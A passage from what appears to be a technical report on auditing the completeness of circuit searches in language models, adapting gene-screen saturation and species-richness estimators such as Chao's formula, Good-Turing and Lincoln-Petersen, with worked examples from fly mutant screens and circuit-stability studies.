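Runs on newly generated prompts agreed much better, with an average overlap of 0.79, and runs on paraphrased prompts reached 0.80. This is odd, because bootstrap resampling is supposed to imitate fresh sampling. On the name task in the base Llama model, the bootstrapped circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for circuits from new prompts. The two sets of runs probably differed in something besides the resampling, such as the number of prompts, so the gap isn't good evidence that fresh prompts give stable circuits.

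Some of the circuits were also so small that a single edge makes a large difference to the overlap. Seven settings of the search on the chat version of Llama produced circuits with between 3 and 33 edges. On the name task, the outputs of all seven circuits differed from the model's on at least 69% of inputs. Circuits that match the model more closely may not be as unstable.

Makou and colleagues provide better evidence on that point, because their circuits mostly worked. Their task uses a string of random words in which the first five reappear at the end, and the model has to continue with the word that followed them the first time. They ran ACDC three times in each of five conditions, which differed in how common the words were, and used fresh words and 1,050 new sequences for each run. Between runs in the same condition, the average overlap was 0.80 in the model with 70 million parameters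 and 0.39 in the one with 1.4 billion. An overlap of 0.39 means two circuits of equal size share about 56% of their edges. About 70% of edges appeared in all three runs in the smallest model, but only 21% to 27% did in the largest.

The differences barely affected performance. A circuit's accuracy on another run's data was 99% to 102% of its accuracy on data from its own run.

The edges that appeared in some runs but not others seem to be mostly borderline. Of the edges specific to one condition, about nine in ten appeared in only one of its three runs. When the researchers ranked every edge by its EAP-IG score, 59% to 84% of these edges ranked too low to be included in a circuit of the same size. Only 20% to 32% of the edges common to all five conditions ranked that low. Connections involving attention heads were also less repeatable than those involving MLP blocks. Capture probability therefore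 varies widely between edges, which will affect the estimates.

For models of a billion parameters or more, Makou and colleagues recommend doing at least five runs and keeping only the edges that most runs select. This is good advice for finding a stable circuit, but an auditor estimating what's missing should also keep the singletons, the edges found in only one run, because they are the main evidence that a search is unfinished.

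*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* also reports 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small, the closest published equivalent to the auditor's table. Of the 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit. About half of those appeared in fewer than a tenth of the circuits, and even the most common edge was absent from 8.5% of them. The runs differed in ablation type, search method and several other settings, so they don't sample one population. Some of the rare edges may be hard to find, while others may belong to the circuit only under an unusual definition of it.

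### Certified stability

Instead of measuring how much circuits vary, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to guarantee that part of a circuit won't. Their procedure works with any search method. It deletes each example in the dataset with probability p, runs the search on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component that appears in more than a share τ of the runs is "certified in", and one that is absent from more than τ of them is "certified out". The procedure abstains on the rest and leaves them out of the circuit. (It also applies a statistical correction because 1,000 runs give only an estimate of each share.) The guarantee covers any change to the dataset that adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

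r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Suppose someone replaces r of the examples. The random deletions remove all r of them in a fraction p^r of the runs, and those runs come out as before. The change can therefore raise or lower a component's share of the runs by at most 1 − p^r. A component whose share started above τ will stay above one half if τ − (1 − p^r) is at least 0.5. Solving for r gives the formula. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the main settings for image models, the largest r is 1. With p = 0.99 and the same τ, it is 59.

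The proof guarantees only that the majority verdict will not change. After the change, a component that was certified as included will still appear in more than half of the runs, but its share of runs could fall below τ, and it would then lose its certificate.

On three tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 38% to 75% fewer edges. On an image classifier, they were about half the size of the ordinary circuits and raised accuracy from 83% to 95%. When Anani and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on the image classifier with 40 different seeds, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.97.

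Anani and colleagues warn that people might mistake certified circuits for complete accounts. Certification guarantees that the verdict on a component won't change, but the verdict can still be wrong. If the underlying search can't detect a component, all 1,000 runs will miss it, and it will be certified as outside the circuit just as firmly as a component that plays no part in the behavior.

The procedure also tends to leave out components that matter only on some inputs. The GPT-2 experiments used 100 prompts per task, so with p = 0.99 each run saw one prompt on average. To be certified as part of the circuit, an edge had to be selected on almost any prompt. A head that helps a model refuse requests only when they are about poisons would fail that test, and raising τ to strengthen the guarantee would make the test even harder to pass. Some components are rightly left out. For the class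 "digital watch", the neurons on which the procedure abstained responded mostly to hands, wrists and other things that tend to appear near watches. But the votes alone don't show whether a component that appears in 40% of runs was selected by mistake or matters only on some inputs.

The vote counts are more useful to the auditor than the certificates. They amount to a table with 1,000 columns and can be very quick to produce. On the image classifier, 1,000 runs took only 2.4 times as long as one, because the researchers stored the scores for each image and repeated only the later steps. ACDC can't use this shortcut because each deletion affects the next measurement. Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten GPU-hours each.

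However, all 1,000 columns came from the same 50 images, so the searches they record are far from independent. An auditor with 5,000 prompts would do better to divide them into 20 separate sets of 250 than to resample them all 1,000 times.

### Matching components

To fill in the table, the auditor has to decide when two runs have found the same component. This is easy for heads, neurons and connections, which have fixed addresses such as "head 3 in layer 8". It is just as easy for features if every run uses the same autoencoder. If the runs use different autoencoders, the auditor has to match features by similarity, and matching errors directly affect the estimates.

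If two runs find the same feature but the matching rule counts it as two different ones, a doubleton becomes two singletons. This lowers f2 by one, raises f1 by two, and adds one to the number of components found, so the search looks less complete than it is. Biologists who count microbes by sequencing their DNA have the same problem, because one misread letter can make a common species look like a new one seen only once. A matching rule that is too loose merges different features, which makes the search look more complete than it is.

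The threshold of 0.7 in the autoencoder studies described earlier is too high for unrelated directions to reach by accident. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, the best match between a random direction and 16,384 others would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15. General features that another dictionary splits into specific ones are harder to match. The auditor should allow each feature at most one partner per dictionary and repeat the estimate at several thresholds, such as 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. It is also worth checking whether some of the singletons activate on the same text as a feature from another run. The simplest solution is to use one autoencoder throughout and vary the prompts.

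### False finds

False finds also create singletons, which build up as the auditor adds runs. Suppose each run on Qwen3-4B wrongly flags two of the model's 1,152 heads because of random noise. Twenty runs would add about 39 false heads to the table, nearly all of them singletons, while most of the real heads would turn up repeatedly. The auditor might conclude that many real heads were still missing when the search had already found them all.

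Null runs, which search for a behavior the network lacks, can measure how common false finds are. Makou and colleagues came across a suitable behavior when they reversed their copying task by asking the model for the word that came before the repeated words. The model got none right, so there was no behavior to explain and they extracted no circuit. An auditor would run the search anyway, with the usual threshold and number of prompts, and count what it flags. For refusal, an auditor could instead replace a component's output on one harmful request with its output on another harmful request. A component that passes the threshold in this test is responding to something other than the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

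This works only if the search can return an empty result. A method that always keeps the top 1% of edges will keep 1% of them in a null run too. With such a method, the auditor can use the scores from the null runs to choose a cutoff that few components exceed by chance.

Comparing a circuit with random ones is a weaker check, because a circuit could beat them even if many of its edges were useless. All 75 circuits in Makou and colleagues' paper beat 100 random sets of the same number of edges.

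Retesting is better when the definition allows it. If membership depends on a component's own average effect, the auditor can measure that effect for every flagged component on the full pool of prompts and remove those that don't qualify. This takes much less computation than testing the whole network because the list is short. Where retesting isn't possible, the statistical correction for false singletons described in the next section can help.

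### Single events and whole sets

The auditor also has to know what counts as one observation, because the formulas depend on it. In Rahn-Lee and colleagues' screen of magnetic bacteria, each mutant separately pointed to a gene, so the 26 mutants were 26 observations, and *mamB* could be hit five times. A circuit search instead returns a set of components at once, and each component is either in the set or not.

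Twenty runs that flag 30 heads each would produce 600 hits but only 20 observations, since the heads in any one run were all found with the same prompts. No head could have a count above 20, however important it was. Ecologists call data like the mutant counts abundance data and data like the circuit counts incidence data. The sample size is the number of hits in formulas for abundance data, and usually the number of runs in formulas for incidence data. An auditor who treated the 600 hits as independent would probably report far too narrow a margin of error. A bootstrap estimate of that margin should be based on resampling whole runs, not individual hits.

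## Estimating from how often each component was found

A search that keeps finding the same components is probably nearly complete, but one that has found half of its components only once has probably missed many more. Geneticists and ecologists have formulas based on this idea, which estimate how many genes or species a search has missed using only a tally of how many it found once, twice, three times and so on. Every such formula requires an assumption about how hard the missing ones are to find.

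### The geneticists' rule

Suppose a trait needs N genes, and a screen produces mutants with an average of m hits per gene. If the hits are rare, independent and equally likely to land on any gene, the number of hits on a gene follows the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k hits is e^(−m) m^k / k!. The chance of no hits is therefore e^(−m), and the fraction of genes found is

saturation = 1 − e^(−m)

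With one hit per gene on average, a screen finds 63% of the genes. With two it finds 86%, and with three 95%.

Barrett (1980), in *The estimation of the number of mutationally silent loci in saturation-mapping experiments*, lists four conditions for the rule to hold. Any single mutation must be very unlikely, all genes must be the same size, they must all mutate equally easily, and the mutagen (the chemical or radiation that causes the mutations) must not favor some genes over others. For a circuit search, the last three conditions mean that every component must have the same capture probability.

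The rule's average m is taken over all N genes, including those with no hits, but N is unknown. Geneticists often mistakenly divide by the number of genes they found instead, which overestimates both m and the saturation because it leaves out the genes with no hits.

Barrett's correction uses the fact that all the hits fall on a fraction 1 − e^(−m) of the genes. The average among the genes found is therefore

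m / (1 − e^(−m)) = observed mean

Statisticians call this fitting a zero-truncated Poisson distribution. You can't isolate m with ordinary algebra, but you can find it by repeatedly multiplying the observed mean by 1 − e^(−m) and using the result as the new m, until m stops changing.

Barrett checked the method on a famous set of records from outside genetics, which lists how many men died from horse kicks in ten Prussian army corps over 20 years. Of the 200 yearly records, 109 had no deaths, 65 had one, 22 had two, three had three and one had four. Barrett hid the 109 and tried to recover them from the rest. The other 91 records contain 122 deaths, a mean of 1.34, which gives m = 0.618 and an estimate of 106 records with no deaths. Using 1.34 as m without the correction would have given only 32. (The closeness of 106 to 109 is partly luck, since the estimate has a standard error of about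 25.)

The correction matters less when most genes have several hits. In the screen of magnetic bacteria described earlier, Rahn-Lee and colleagues found 26 mutants in ten genes and took m to be 2.6. Since e^(−2.6) is 0.074, they reported that they had identified 92.6% of the genes their method could find. Barrett's correction lowers m to 2.35 and the saturation to 90.5%. By either estimate, about one gene is missing.

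They also describe 0.074 as the probability that other targets remain unfound, but it is the probability of missing one particular gene. The probability of missing at least one gene is much higher. If there were 11 genes, all equally easy to find, a screen with 26 mutants would miss one or more of them about two times in three.

The researchers know that their screen missed at least one gene. One mutant had lost a long stretch of DNA that includes *tauE*, one of the ten genes. Restoring *tauE* did little to make the mutant magnetic again, so the stretch must contain at least one other necessary gene. The screen also produced no mutants in *mamM*, *mamO* or *mamE*, which are important in related magnetic bacteria. If those three genes and one more gene in the lost stretch are all necessary, the screen found ten of 14, or 71%.

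Circuit searches usually violate Barrett's first condition, because a component may well turn up in half of the runs. For T runs with the same capture probability p, the chance of missing a component every time is (1 − p)^T instead of e^(−m). In the previous section's invented table, four runs found five heads a total of 11 times, an average of 2.2 times each. The corrected Poisson rule gives a missed fraction of 16%, while using (1 − p)^T gives p = 0.52 and a missed fraction of only 5%.

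### When some components are easier to find

Unequal capture probabilities cause much larger errors than a miscalculated average. If 50 of 100 genes receive five hits each on average and the other 50 receive 0.2, a screen will find nearly all of the first 50 and about nine of the rest, and miss 41. The 59 genes found average 4.4 hits each. Because the easily hit genes raise this average, the corrected Poisson rule would give an estimate of less than one missing gene.

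Real screens look more like this than like the Poisson model. Barrett tested six tables of fly mutants, some of them successive versions of the same data, and none fitted the model. In one table of 36 genes, one gene had 35 hits and 13 genes had only one or two. The Poisson model predicted about four genes with so few. *A Genetic Screen for Mutants with Supersized Lipid Droplets in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports a worm screen in which four of the 13 genes had more than 15 mutants each and four had just one.

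Part of the trouble in Barrett's fly data came from pooling experiments that used different mutagens. When he separated them, most of the smaller tables passed the test. But he warns that a small sample will often pass even when the assumption is false, and two of the larger single-mutagen tables still failed. Independent experiments also kept finding the same two hot spots, the genes *zw1* and *zw2*. Some genes may be hit more often partly because they are longer. Assuming mutation rates proportional to gene length reproduced the results of Tokunaga and colleagues in mouse cells, while assuming equal rates did not.

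Barrett advised collecting so many mutants that no gene has only a few hits. He points out that even then, the screen could miss genes that the mutagen doesn't affect or whose loss the screen can't detect.

Circuits are probably at least as uneven. A head whose effect is far above the threshold will turn up in every run, while one just above it will turn up in only some. As described earlier, the edges that varied between Makou and colleagues' runs were mostly borderline.

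One remedy is to let the hit rate vary between genes according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with a shape parameter k. A large k means that the genes are nearly alike, and a small k means that a few genes take most of the hits. If m is the average rate over all genes, then

fraction missed = (k / (k + m))^k

With m = 2.6, the fraction missed is 7% when all genes are alike, 28% when k is 1, and 40% when k is 0.5. The researcher estimates k and m together by finding the values that make the observed tally most probable.

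Geneticists have applied this approach to eight published mutant screens. It fitted significantly better than the single-rate Poisson model, and the plausible range for the number of missing genes was much wider than earlier claims about saturation had implied. Dividing the genes into a few classes with different rates, instead of using a gamma distribution, gave broadly similar results. For one region of the fly genome, an independent estimate of the number of undetected genes, based on the DNA sequence, fell within the predicted range, which is encouraging, although the width of the range made this agreement more likely.

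### How likely the next hit is to be new

Estimating the chance that the next hit will be new is much easier than estimating how many components are missing. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked out how to estimate that chance while breaking codes in the Second World War. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) repeats an argument of Good's that needs almost no mathematics.

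Suppose a screen has produced n hits and one more arrives. If it falls on a new component, that component will be a singleton in the enlarged sample. The order of the hits doesn't matter, so the last hit is as likely as any other to be a singleton. The enlarged sample has n + 1 hits, and about f1 of them are singletons. For a reasonably large n, this gives

missing mass ≈ f1 / n

Two of the 26 hits in the magnetosome screen were in genes hit only once, so the next mutant would have had about an 8% chance of revealing a new gene. This estimate holds even if some genes are easier to hit than others.

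An auditor could easily confuse the missing mass with the fraction missed. In the example of 100 genes, a typical screen would produce 260 hits and about ten singletons, for a missing mass of 4%, but the fraction missed is 41%. The missing genes are rarely hit, so even together they account for few of the hits. A report of "96% coverage" would be true in Turing's sense but would badly mislead anyone who took it to mean that the search had found 96% of the components.

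For repeated runs, the corresponding quantity is f1/T, the number of new components to expect in one more run. This is because leaving out one run removes only that run's singletons from the table, an average of f1/T components across the T runs. In the invented table with two singletons and four runs, a fifth run should add about half a head. This helps in deciding whether another run is worth the computing time, but it doesn't estimate how many heads would still be missing.

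### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao published the most widely used estimate of the number missing in 1984. It needs only the singletons and doubletons. If all N components have the same average number of hits m, the Poisson distribution gives

f0 = N e^(−m)

f1 = N m e^(−m)

f2 = N m² e^(−m) / 2

Squaring f1 and dividing by 2 f2 cancels the unknown m and leaves N e^(−m), which is f0.

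Geneticists seem to have had this formula decades earlier. Barrett describes a method, published by Alikhanian in 1937, that also used only the genes hit once and twice. Barrett reports that it gives 96.02 for the horse-kick data, which equals 65² / (2 × 22). He objected that the method ignores most of the data and, like his own, fails when genes differ in how easily they mutate.

Chao showed that the formula still has a meaning in that case. Let r be the expected number of hits on a component, which may now differ between components. The expected values become

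f0 = sum of e^(−r)

f1 = sum of r e^(−r)

2 f2 = sum of r² e^(−r)

where each sum runs over all the components. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, implies that the square of the middle sum can't exceed the product of the other two. So f1² is at most f0 × 2 f2, and therefore

f0 ≥ f1² / (2 f2)

The ratio of doubletons to singletons indicates how easy it is to find the components that have turned up once or twice. The formula assumes the missing components are just as easy to find. They are generally harder, which is why they are missing, so the formula tends to underestimate how many there are. Its estimate is correct on average only when all components are equally easy to find.

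Chao's minimum can be much higher than the Poisson estimate and still be far below the true number. In the example of 100 genes, the expected counts are 9.9 singletons and 5.0 doubletons, which give a minimum of ten missing genes. The Poisson estimate is less than one, and the true number is 41. In the table of 36 fly genes that Barrett tested, ten genes had one hit and three had two. The corrected Poisson rule gives 0.2 missing genes, while Chao's formula gives at least 17.

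Béguinot (2014), in *An Algebraic Derivation of Chao's Estimator of the Number of Species*, offers an explanation for why ecologists often find the formula more accurate than they would expect of a lower bound. The formula is unbiased if the number of missing species falls exponentially as the sample grows, and Béguinot argues that common patterns of abundance come close to this. They can only come close, because each species' chance of being missed falls exponentially at its own rate, and a sum of exponentials with different rates is never exactly exponential. It is also doubtful that an argument about natural communities applies to attention heads.

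Two modifications matter in practice. The formula is undefined when there are no doubletons and jumps around when there are few, so many researchers use a bias-corrected form:

f0 ≈ f1 (f1 − 1) / (2 (f2 + 1))

For the 36 fly genes, this form gives 11 instead of 17. Its derivation assumes that the species are equally common, so it's a practical fix, and only the original is guaranteed to give a lower bound.

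The other modification is for repeated runs, where a component can be found at most once per run. Replacing the Poisson distribution with the binomial in the same derivation produces the version known as Chao2:

f0 ≥ ((T − 1) / T) × f1² / (2 f2)

T is the number of runs. The bias-corrected form is also multiplied by (T − 1)/T, which is 0.75 for four runs and 0.95 for 20. In the invented table, with two singletons and one doubleton, Chao2 gives 1.5 missing heads and its bias-corrected form gives 0.4, so with so few heads the estimate depends heavily on the choice of formula.

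All of these formulas use only components that at least one run has found. A component with a capture probability of zero adds one to f0 and nothing to f1 or f2, so it does not affect the estimate.

### Four screens of the fly X chromosome

In *A Germline Clone Screen on the X Chromosome Reveals Novel Meiotic Mutants* (Collins, Callicoat and colleagues, 2012), the researchers looked for genes on the X chromosome that fruit flies need to sort their chromosomes correctly when they make eggs. They screened 121,048 damaged chromosomes and combined their results with those of three earlier screens. The combined table has 33 mutants in 11 genes:

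| Times hit | Genes |
|---|---|
| 1 | *mei-38*, *Klp3A*, *mei-P26*, *mei-41*, *mei-826* |
| 2 | *nod* |
| 3 | *hdm*, *mei-217*, *mei-39* |
| 4 | *mei-9* |
| 13 | *mei-218* |

With an average of three mutants per gene found, the uncorrected Poisson rule gives a saturation of 95%. Collins and colleagues report this figure but are wary of it, because *mei-218* alone accounts for 13 of the 33 mutants. Leaving *mei-218* out lowers the estimate to 86.5%, though they note that deciding which genes to exclude is awkward. They still conclude that the chromosome is approaching saturation.

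They did not use Chao's formula. With five singletons and one doubleton, the bias-corrected form gives 5 × 4 / (2 × 2) = 5 missing genes, for a total of 16 and a saturation of 69%. The original form gives 25/2 = 12.5 missing genes, for a total of 23.5 and a saturation of 47%. Both results, and everything in the next table except the 95%, are this report's own calculations from the combined list of mutants.

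The table includes two other well-known estimators, whose formulas appear in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025). The jackknife estimates the number of missing components as f1, or as 2 f1 − f2 in its second-order form. ACE estimates it from the components found ten times or fewer, adjusting for how unevenly the hits are spread across them.

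| Method | Genes missing | Total | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, uncorrected | 0.6 | 11.6 | 95% |
| Poisson, with Barrett's correction | 0.7 | 11.7 | 94% |
| ACE | 4.2 | 15.2 | 73% |
| Chao1, bias-corrected | 5 | 16 | 69% |
| First-order jackknife | 5 | 16 | 69% |
| Gamma, k = 1 | 5.5 | 16.5 | 67% |
| Second-order jackknife | 9 | 20 | 55% |
| Gamma, k = 0.5 | 11 | 22 | 50% |
| Chao1, original | 12.5 | 23.5 | 47% |

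The data rule out the first two rows fairly convincingly but don't show which of the other rows is right. A gamma distribution with k = 1 makes the observed counts about 1,000 times as probable as equal rates do. Setting k to 0.5 makes them 1.5 times as probable as k = 1 does. The fit keeps improving slightly as k approaches zero, where the estimated number of missing genes grows without limit, so choosing the k that fits best gives no useful estimate.

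The estimates are also sensitive to small changes in the data. One more mutant in any of the five singleton genes would have left four singletons and two doubletons, lowering the original Chao estimate from 23.5 genes to 15. The usual 95% interval around 23.5 runs from about 13 to 105. Even 105 isn't an upper limit on the number of genes, because the interval describes the uncertainty in a lower bound.

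The screens' results also count against the 95% figure. Collins and colleagues identified no *mei-38* mutants, though they say that they should have found some if they were truly screening to saturation, because these mutants are very fertile. They also had five weaker mutants, in three groups, which they couldn't assign to genes and left out of the table. Some of these might be in *mei-38* or *hdm*, and others might be in genes nobody has identified. As with circuits, the total depends on how weak an effect can be and still count.

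The four screens also didn't sample the same genes, which is a more basic problem. The largest could recover only mutants that remained reasonably fertile, and strong mutations in three of the five singletons (*Klp3A*, *mei-P26* and *mei-41*) greatly reduce or eliminate fertility. These three may be singletons because the largest screen could hardly detect them. An auditor who pools runs of different search methods will create singletons in the same way.

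The fourth screen raised estimated saturation from 88% to 95% by the uncorrected Poisson rule but lowered it from 73% to 69% by the bias-corrected Chao formula. The Chao figure fell because the screen found two new genes and five genes had still been found only once. Chao's estimate of the total is a lower bound that tends to rise as data accumulate, so a fall in estimated saturation doesn't mean the search has gone wrong. An auditor should recalculate the estimate after each run and distrust it while the estimated total is still rising.

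### Predicting what more searching would find

Researchers often want to know how many new components a given amount of extra searching would find. They sometimes estimate this with a discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct components found against the number of hits or runs. They fit a curve that levels off and treat its ceiling as the total number of components. The estimate depends heavily on the curve they choose, since several may fit the early part equally well but level off at different heights.

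Good and his colleague Toulmin found a way to extrapolate without choosing a curve. If t is the amount of new searching divided by the amount already done, the expected number of new components is

f1 t − f2 t² + f3 t³ − f4 t⁴ + …

Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, illustrate the formula with the butterflies that the naturalist Corbet trapped in Malaya over two years in the 1940s. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. For another two years of trapping, t is 1 and the formula gives 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species.

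The fly screens allow a small test of the formula. The first three screens had produced 19 mutants in nine genes, with five singletons, two doubletons, one gene hit three times and one hit seven times. The fourth screen added 14 mutants to the table, so t was 0.74. The formula would have predicted 3.1 new genes, and the screen found two. That is a fair forecast for such a small data set, especially since the fourth screen worked differently from the others.

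The formula is nearly unbiased up to t = 1, when the new search is as large as the old one. Beyond that, the powers of t grow so quickly that the result becomes meaningless. If the new search were three times as large as the four fly screens combined, *mei-218*, with its 13 hits, would alone add 3^13, or about 1.6 million, new genes to the forecast.

Orlitsky and colleagues cut the series off at a random point and average over many possible cutoffs, which makes most of the errors cancel. They prove that this works for values of t up to roughly the logarithm of the sample size, whatever the capture probabilities are, and that no method can do much better in general. The proof covers repeated runs as well as single hits. To double the largest t the method can handle, an auditor would need to square the sample size, for example by going from 100 runs to 10,000.

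No such guarantee exists for the total number of components. Orlitsky and colleagues note that every method with a guarantee for the total assumes a known minimum capture probability. Without that minimum, any number of components could be too rare to have appeared yet, so none of these estimators can provide an upper limit on its own.

### How the estimators compare

Schmitz and Rahmann ran a large comparison of these methods. They simulated nine populations, each with 100,000 individuals and 10,000 species, and drew samples containing 1% to 90% of the individuals. In some populations the species were all equally common, and in others a few species dominated. They also sampled real data on immune cells, gut bacteria in chickens, and reef fish.

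No estimator was best throughout. Chao1 and ACE were among the most accurate of the methods that don't need to know the size of the population, but their estimates were far too low when the sample was 5% of the population or less, or when there were many rare species. More elaborate methods produced both overestimates and underestimates, sometimes by a factor of ten. The Poisson method did poorly enough that Schmitz and Rahmann left it out of the tests on real data, along with the jackknife.

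In one simulated population, Chao1 overestimated the total once the sample included more than 40% of the individuals. The proof that Chao1 is a lower bound assumes that sampling doesn't deplete the population, but a sample that large does. If an auditor divides a small, fixed pool of prompts among the runs, the estimate could also be too high once the runs have used most of the prompts.

Methods that use the size of the population did better, and could often predict the number of species in a sample ten times as large. The program PreSeq was among the best for small samples. An auditor has no total population of refusals to use, but could run the search on 500 prompts and use such a method to predict what it would find on all 5,000 available prompts.

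For an audit, the bias-corrected Chao2 is a sensible default. It takes seconds to compute and does reasonably well in comparisons. It usually underestimates the number of missing components, so the auditor should present the result as a rough minimum. If Chao2 estimates that ten components are missing and the search has found 30, the search has probably missed at least 25% of the total.

### Correcting for false singletons

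That reasoning fails if many of the singletons are false finds. In the previous section's example, 20 runs each flag two false heads. If every real head turns up in nearly every run, a typical result would be 38 false singletons and one false doubleton. The bias-corrected Chao2 would then estimate that 334 heads are missing when none are.

Many biologists who count microbes from DNA deal with false species by deleting all the singletons, which also deletes the evidence that the estimators need. Chiu and Chao instead estimate how many singletons there should be, given the numbers of species found two, three and four times:

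f1 ≈ 2 f2² / (3 f3) + 2 f2 × (f2 / (3 f3) − f3 / (4 f4))

The first term comes from applying the inequality behind Chao's formula one step further along the tally, and the second reduces its bias. In a sample of viral DNA from pig feces, 8,025 of the 8,833 apparent species were singletons. The next three counts, f2 = 605, f3 = 129 and f4 = 41, imply only 2,831 singletons. The correction lowered the estimated total from 62,057 species to 10,261.

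In simulations where one observation in ten was a false new species, the corrected number of singletons was much closer to the truth than the raw number, though it was too low in small samples when some species were much more common than others. The correction changed little when there were no errors, so a large gap between the observed and corrected numbers is a sign of false finds. A singleton count that keeps rising as the sample grows is another sign, because the number of real singletons eventually falls while false ones accumulate. An auditor can watch for this by plotting f1 after every run.

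The correction needs far more data than most circuit searches produce. It gives minus one singleton for the meiotic screens. In the example with 38 false singletons, no head would have been found exactly three or four times, so the formula would divide by zero. The correction might work for connections or autoencoder latents, where a search can return thousands of components. For heads, retesting each singleton on the full pool of prompts is simpler and more reliable.

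### Uses on language models

Researchers have begun applying these estimators to the inputs and outputs of language models, rather than to their components. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, asked a model 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. Its answers had six different meanings. It named Saudi Arabia eight times, two other countries twice each, and three others once each.

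With three singletons in 15 answers, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 0.20. Vipulanandan and colleagues put the true value at 0.21, based on the probabilities of the six meanings that had appeared. Chao's formula gives 3² / (2 × 2) = 2.25 missing meanings. The researchers assumed that the remaining probability was divided among 21 rare meanings. Under that assumption, Chao's estimate is too low by a factor of about nine, even though the Good–Turing estimate is almost exact.

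Their main concern is that a few more or fewer singletons can change the results drastically when samples are small. They propose moving the estimated missing mass toward 0.5 when singletons make up much of the sample, because they consider a less committed estimate safer when evidence is limited. In 360 experiments on artificial data and collections of text, this made the estimates more stable, mainly when samples were small and rare items were common. For an auditor with five runs, the estimate of what is missing may be less certain than the list of what was found.

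*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* by Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) comes closer to the auditor's task. The researchers looked for short pieces of text that improve a model's performance on a task when added to its prompt, such as "no filler words" for a task about concise writing. They collected candidates from web searches, a language model's suggestions, and an existing program that optimizes prompts. They discarded any that didn't repeatedly change the model's behavior, the same safeguard as retesting singletons. They then matched the rest across samples by shared words and used the bias-corrected Chao1 to estimate how many remained undiscovered.

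Spangher and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound and acknowledge that their samples weren't fully independent, because each source supplied its candidates in one batch. They also say that the estimate covers only what their three sources would eventually have produced. It therefore excludes any useful phrase that none of those sources would ever suggest.

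## Estimating from the overlap between searches

A tally of how often each component was found doesn't record which search found it. If an auditor has run two or more kinds of search, the overlap between their results is evidence of how much they all missed, just as the share of marked fish in a second catch is evidence of how many fish were never caught. With circuits, however, two searches may also agree because they miss the same components, and the overlap alone doesn't distinguish this from completeness.

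### Two searches

Suppose one search flags 30 heads and a second flags 40, and 24 heads are on both lists. The first search found 24 of the second search's 40 heads, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the heads that belong to the behavior, its 30 heads are 60% of the total, and the total is 50. With n1 and n2 for the lengths of the two lists, n12 for the number of components on both, and N for the unknown total, the reasoning is

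n1 / N ≈ n12 / n2

N ≈ n1 × n2 / n12

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. The two searches have found 46 different heads between them, so about four are missing. The number missing also has a formula of its own:

f0 ≈ (found only by the first) × (found only by the second) / (found by both)

Here that is 6 × 16 / 24 = 4.

The estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, because the overlap is in the denominator. If the same two lists had only two heads in common, the estimate would be 600. With one in common it would be 1,200, and with none there would be no answer. The statistician Douglas Chapman's correction adds one to each count:

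N ≈ (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (n12 + 1) − 1

It gives 49.8 in the example. Its standard error is the square root of

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − n12)(n2 − n12) / ((n12 + 1)² (n12 + 2))

which is 2.7 heads here. A 95% interval therefore runs from 46, the number already found, to about 55. A small overlap gives a much wider interval. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* used the overlap between collections of statements such as "virus causes sickness" to estimate how many such links people believe in. The collections covered an estimated 0.198% of them, with a margin of 0.174 percentage points either way.

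### What has to be true of the searches

The population must stay the same between searches. This is easier to ensure in a frozen network than in a lake, since its weights don't change and no heads are born or die. The auditor only has to keep the definition of the behavior fixed. Being found must not change a component's chance of being found again, either. A trapped animal may learn to avoid traps, but flagging a head leaves the network as it was. (Switching off the first search's finds before running the second would break this rule, because backup components may then take over.)

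The auditor must also match components correctly, which is difficult only for features from different autoencoders. Missed matches shrink the overlap and make the estimate of N too large, while false matches make the estimate too small. In one of Theodoro's simulations of incomplete AI-agent logs, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions 95% of the time when exact identifiers linked the records. When he matched records by what the action did, the interval contained the true number only 40% of the time, because different actions can have the same effect.

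False finds cause a similar error, since two searches seldom make the same mistake. If six of the 30 heads in the example and six of the 40 were false, with none of the false ones on both lists, the correct estimate would be 24 × 34 / 24 = 34. The second search would have found all 34, so the four heads estimated to be missing would not exist.

The remaining two conditions are the hardest to meet. The searches must be independent, meaning that whether one finds a component doesn't affect whether the other does. At least one of them must also be equally likely to find every component. Ordinary circuit searches don't meet the second condition, because they find strong components more easily than weak ones.

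An auditor can design a second search that is equally likely to find every connection that belongs to the behavior, whether its effect is large or barely above the threshold. One way is to pick 3,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections at random and test each one on the full pool of prompts, which gives every connection a 9% chance of being in the sample. If 60 of the 3,000 belong to the behavior and the original search had flagged 45 of those, the original search probably found about 75% of the behavior's connections. The drawback is that the sample contains few of these connections when they are rare. If only 200 belonged to the behavior, the sample would include about 18.

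### When both searches miss the same components

A little algebra shows what happens when these conditions fail. Let p be the average chance that the first search finds a component, and q the average chance that the second does. If the searches were independent and one of them treated all components equally, both would find a given component with probability p × q. Let c be the amount by which the real probability exceeds this. The expected counts are n1 = Np, n2 = Nq and n12 = N(pq + c), so

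Lincoln–Petersen estimate ≈ N / (1 + c / (pq))

When c is zero, the estimate is right. When c is positive, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

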